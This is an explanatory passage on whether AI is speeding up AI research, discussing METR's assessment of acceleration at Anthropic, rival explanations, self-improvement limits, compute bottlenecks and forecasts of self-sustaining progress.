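Rewriting the software around a fixed model removes obstacles that stop the model from using its abilities. Suppose a test has 100 tasks. The model currently solves 20, and with ideal software it could solve 60 within a given budget. If each round recovers a quarter of the remaining gap, the score rises to 30, then 37.5, then about 43, and never passes 60. If the agent also gets better at improving the software and starts recovering half the gap each round, the score approaches 60 sooner but still can't pass it. AIDE47's behaviour as the outer agent fits this pattern.

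The fixed model also supplies the ideas for changes, so the loop may run out of good ones before it reaches the limit. Some improvements only compensate for the weaknesses of a particular model. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent, which the system had tested with OpenAI's o3-mini, beat the starting agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the system's best SWE-bench agent worked even better with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scored 59.5% compared with 19% for the starting agent.

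The limit may be high, because software can get much more reliable results from an unreliable model by dividing a problem into pieces, voting on every step or calling a proof checker. MAKER, for example, made a million correct moves with such a model. More inference compute can raise the limit further, but it comes from outside the system.

An agent could escape the limit by changing the model as well. Code can express any computation, including training a new model, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that future versions could rewrite their own training scripts. Few agents do this well so far. 虎嗅网 reports that most agents did not modify the core learning algorithm on AI4AI-Bench, a test of AI systems' ability to improve AI. A loop that includes training could reach a higher level, but each round would be much slower and more expensive than editing a prompt.

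## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

AI companies already run the widest loop, in which AI helps with the research behind its successor. Outsiders cannot repeat this on the same scale, so the evidence consists of the companies' internal records, surveys of their staff, and tests of particular parts of the research work.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied the company's internal data on training compute, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models.

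METR found that scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

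The acceleration fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two possible explanations, that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means that without the extra help from AI, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about that share.

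Readers can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. It is some reassurance that METR took no payment and had the right to disclose that there were redactions. Still, the published evidence is much stronger for the claim that progress sped up than for any particular cause.

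Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private central estimate was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

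### A rival explanation

Progress had sped up once before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The speedup began at about the time developers started training models to reason at length, when coding agents were still too weak to have caused it.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) pointed out that the 2024 acceleration came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's trend steepened only in late 2025, by a similar factor. Each company's scores followed a roughly straight line before its change and another after it. Anthropic may therefore have got the same one-time gain from large-scale reinforcement learning about a year after OpenAI.

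METR also thinks factors other than AI contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it attributes most of the current pace to AI. Both claims could be true if reinforcement learning started the acceleration and AI assistance has since kept it going. The public data cover too few models to separate the two causes.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding the unreleased internal models made that explanation much harder to defend and raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

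### Why one doubling does not show compounding

Suppose a company's models used to gain 8 index points a year and then gained 16. The table shows three ways progress could continue.

| | Before | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The help from AI fades | 8 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| The new pace lasts | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| The gains compound | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

All three look the same at the end of the first year, which is all METR could observe. Self-sustaining acceleration would mean the pace kept rising without any growth in chips or staff, but Anthropic was adding both.

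Even keeping the new pace may require AI to become steadily more helpful. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more research labour it would take for AI capability to grow twice as fast. A model's capability depends on its training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use that compute. If compute keeps growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments stay the same, this faster improvement requires about four to nine times as much labour.

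Cotra concludes that Anthropic's researchers may now be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the same amount of AI help produces less progress each month. If the speed-up stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate.

Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the speed-up could instead grow very quickly, and that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. The tenfold figure is derived from the measured doubling and a simple model of research, so it isn't independent evidence that AI caused the doubling. It is similar to some Anthropic employees' estimates in informal polls, which went as high as twelvefold, but METR gave those answers little weight because respondents had not thought about them for long.

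### Anthropic's own figures

The Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's in-house research group, published more direct measures of AI's contribution to AI research in June 2026. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited these figures and that Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

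Anthropic also tests each new model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The possible speedup depends on how inefficient the code was to begin with, so these results do not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times faster. They do show rapid progress on optimisation tasks with a fixed goal and score.

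Anthropic also tested models' research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unproductive detour, and had various models propose a next step from the work up to that point. A separate copy of Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, judged whether the model's or the researcher's choice was better. The best model's choice won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the researchers had chosen badly at all of these moments, and when their next steps had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

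Human code review became a bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing most of the code. Claude now reviews changes too, and the company estimates that its reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

### From more code to more research

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them, so the fourfold estimate needs independent support. In a randomised trial in early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR (2026) thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but it could not measure the change well. This was because it had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and because some developers ran several agents at once, which made their working time hard to record.

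Surveys outside Anthropic have given smaller estimates. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's staff survey for its small sample and how it framed its questions, and said the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to infer the gain in researchers' output from the eightfold increase in code. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, several standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled that output. Others at METR disagree, and the condition is hard to meet because AI models often write longer code than people do. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a fourfold gain as very unlikely, if that means AI helps as much as having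 every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times faster.

These doubts predate METR's assessment. If AI caused most of the doubling, researchers must be gaining more from it than many people thought in the spring.

### A threshold of 15% per index point

Whether the loop can sustain its own acceleration depends on how much each improvement in the model helps research. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much help would be enough, using three quantities that have to multiply to more than 1:

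(return to research) × (research gain per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the long-run percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more research effort, or λ/β in Jones's model of research. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithms had been getting about three times as efficient each year while staff and chips also roughly tripled. The figure of 6.5 comes from the past relationship between training compute and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It means that models gain one point on the index when algorithms become about 15% more efficient.

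With a return of 1, that takes about 15% more research effort. So the loop sustains its own acceleration only if a model that is one point better makes research at least 15% more productive. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to raise Anthropic's research productivity by at least 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual gain by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Even if the fourfold gain that staff later reported was real, it amounts to only about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. A twofold gain would amount to about 4% per point.

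But the 9% is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising. Cotra's tenfold speed-up would increase total research effort only about threefold if labour and experiments matter equally. Spread over 16 points, that increase is about 7% per point. If nearly all of it came from the latest seven or eight points, however, the gain per point over that stretch would have passed the threshold. We therefore can't tell from an average since early 2025 whether the newest models have crossed it.

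### The return to software research

The threshold is just as sensitive to the return to research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that past progress in software was consistent with a return above 1. In related work that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With those figures, the condition above requires a gain per index point of about 13% at the central estimate, 38% at the bottom of the range and 4% at the top. The 9% estimate exceeds only the last of these.

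More recent data do not narrow the range much. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that the algorithms used across all stages of training become ten times as efficient every year. If research effort still triples each year, the return is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. But research effort may now be growing much faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is more than tripling each year, the return is lower than 2.1 and the threshold is higher than 7%.

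So "not yet self-sustaining" is a reasonable central estimate but a fragile one. Companies could do much to settle the question by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on AI labour spending.

### Experiments that thought cannot replace

AI adds labour to research, but researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Suppose that labour and compute for experiments start out equally important and compute stays fixed. The effect of more labour then depends on how well it can replace compute:

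| Increase in labour | Labour can replace compute | Partial replacement | Each limits the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 5.5 times as much research | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100-fold | 50.5 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |

The middle column uses the assumption from Cotra's calculation. In the last column, no amount of thought can make research more than twice as productive.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. They used data on staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour could easily replace compute in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which accounted for experiments on the largest models needing more compute as those models grow. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill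 and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling at Anthropic rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck view, because more labour has apparently made progress about twice as fast without running into a shortage of experiments. Cotra calculates that this required algorithms to improve two to three times as fast, which the last column does not allow. But the argument depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration. Davidson also thinks compute could become a bottleneck somewhat later, which was always the more plausible version of the view.

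A related problem is that some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which progress in the first stage of training made small models about 1.5 times as efficient each year, and the largest models about 2.5 times. If many future improvements also need larger training runs to be useful, faster thinking alone will not keep up the pace. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. This finding counts against both concerns, but Anthropic redacted the details.

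Davidson therefore treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating afterwards, since this depends on how well extra labour can replace compute. An experiment could help settle this. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, more cheaply, vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both would be cheaper still.

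### Research without a clear score

The evidence is more mixed outside optimisation problems with a fixed score. Cunningham and colleagues summarise tests by AI companies in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but had low success rates on complex debugging.

Studies of AI doing research have mixed results. Cunningham and colleagues cite two of them. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) described four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in judging what was worth doing and in carrying it out. In the study of unpublished research questions that Salvaggio describes, agents could handle the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed.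 Running experiments may therefore be a different ability from producing a finding that specialists accept. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's judgement in choosing goals still falls well short of people's.

The most impressive result in the other direction comes from Anthropic, which had agents work on an open problem in AI safety, how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Each method's score was the share of a performance gap it closed. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents could test each idea against a reliable score, and other self-improvement loops have also worked best under that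 condition.

These results are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic argues that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas are years apart. If so, faster engineering can speed up progress considerably while people still choose the direction, but there may then be too few good directions to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI's unaided attempts to optimise algorithms may soon reach diminishing returns, as the easiest improvements run out.

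METR's measurements can't show whether harder work has sped up as much. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the 2024 acceleration, which it documented mainly in programming and mathematics. A laboratory could therefore get much better at raising its test scores without improving as much at finding the next major method.

### Forecasts that were too low

Several forecasters did not expect progress this fast. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) how likely it was that effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The experts' median probability was 20%, and the superforecasters' was 8%. A doubling at one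 company makes these estimates look low, though it does not prove the forecasters wrong.

Some people who study the question closely were surprised too. Davidson writes that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and thinks anyone who had to revise their views a lot had misjudged the earlier evidence.

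These surprises give reason to distrust forecasts that assume progress will soon slow down. They are weaker evidence for compounding, because forecasters can underestimate steady exponential growth as easily as growth that speeds itself up. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might automate nearly all of it by the end of that year. That forecast assumes that the gains on well-specified tasks will extend to choosing what to work on, where the evidence of gains is so far much weaker.
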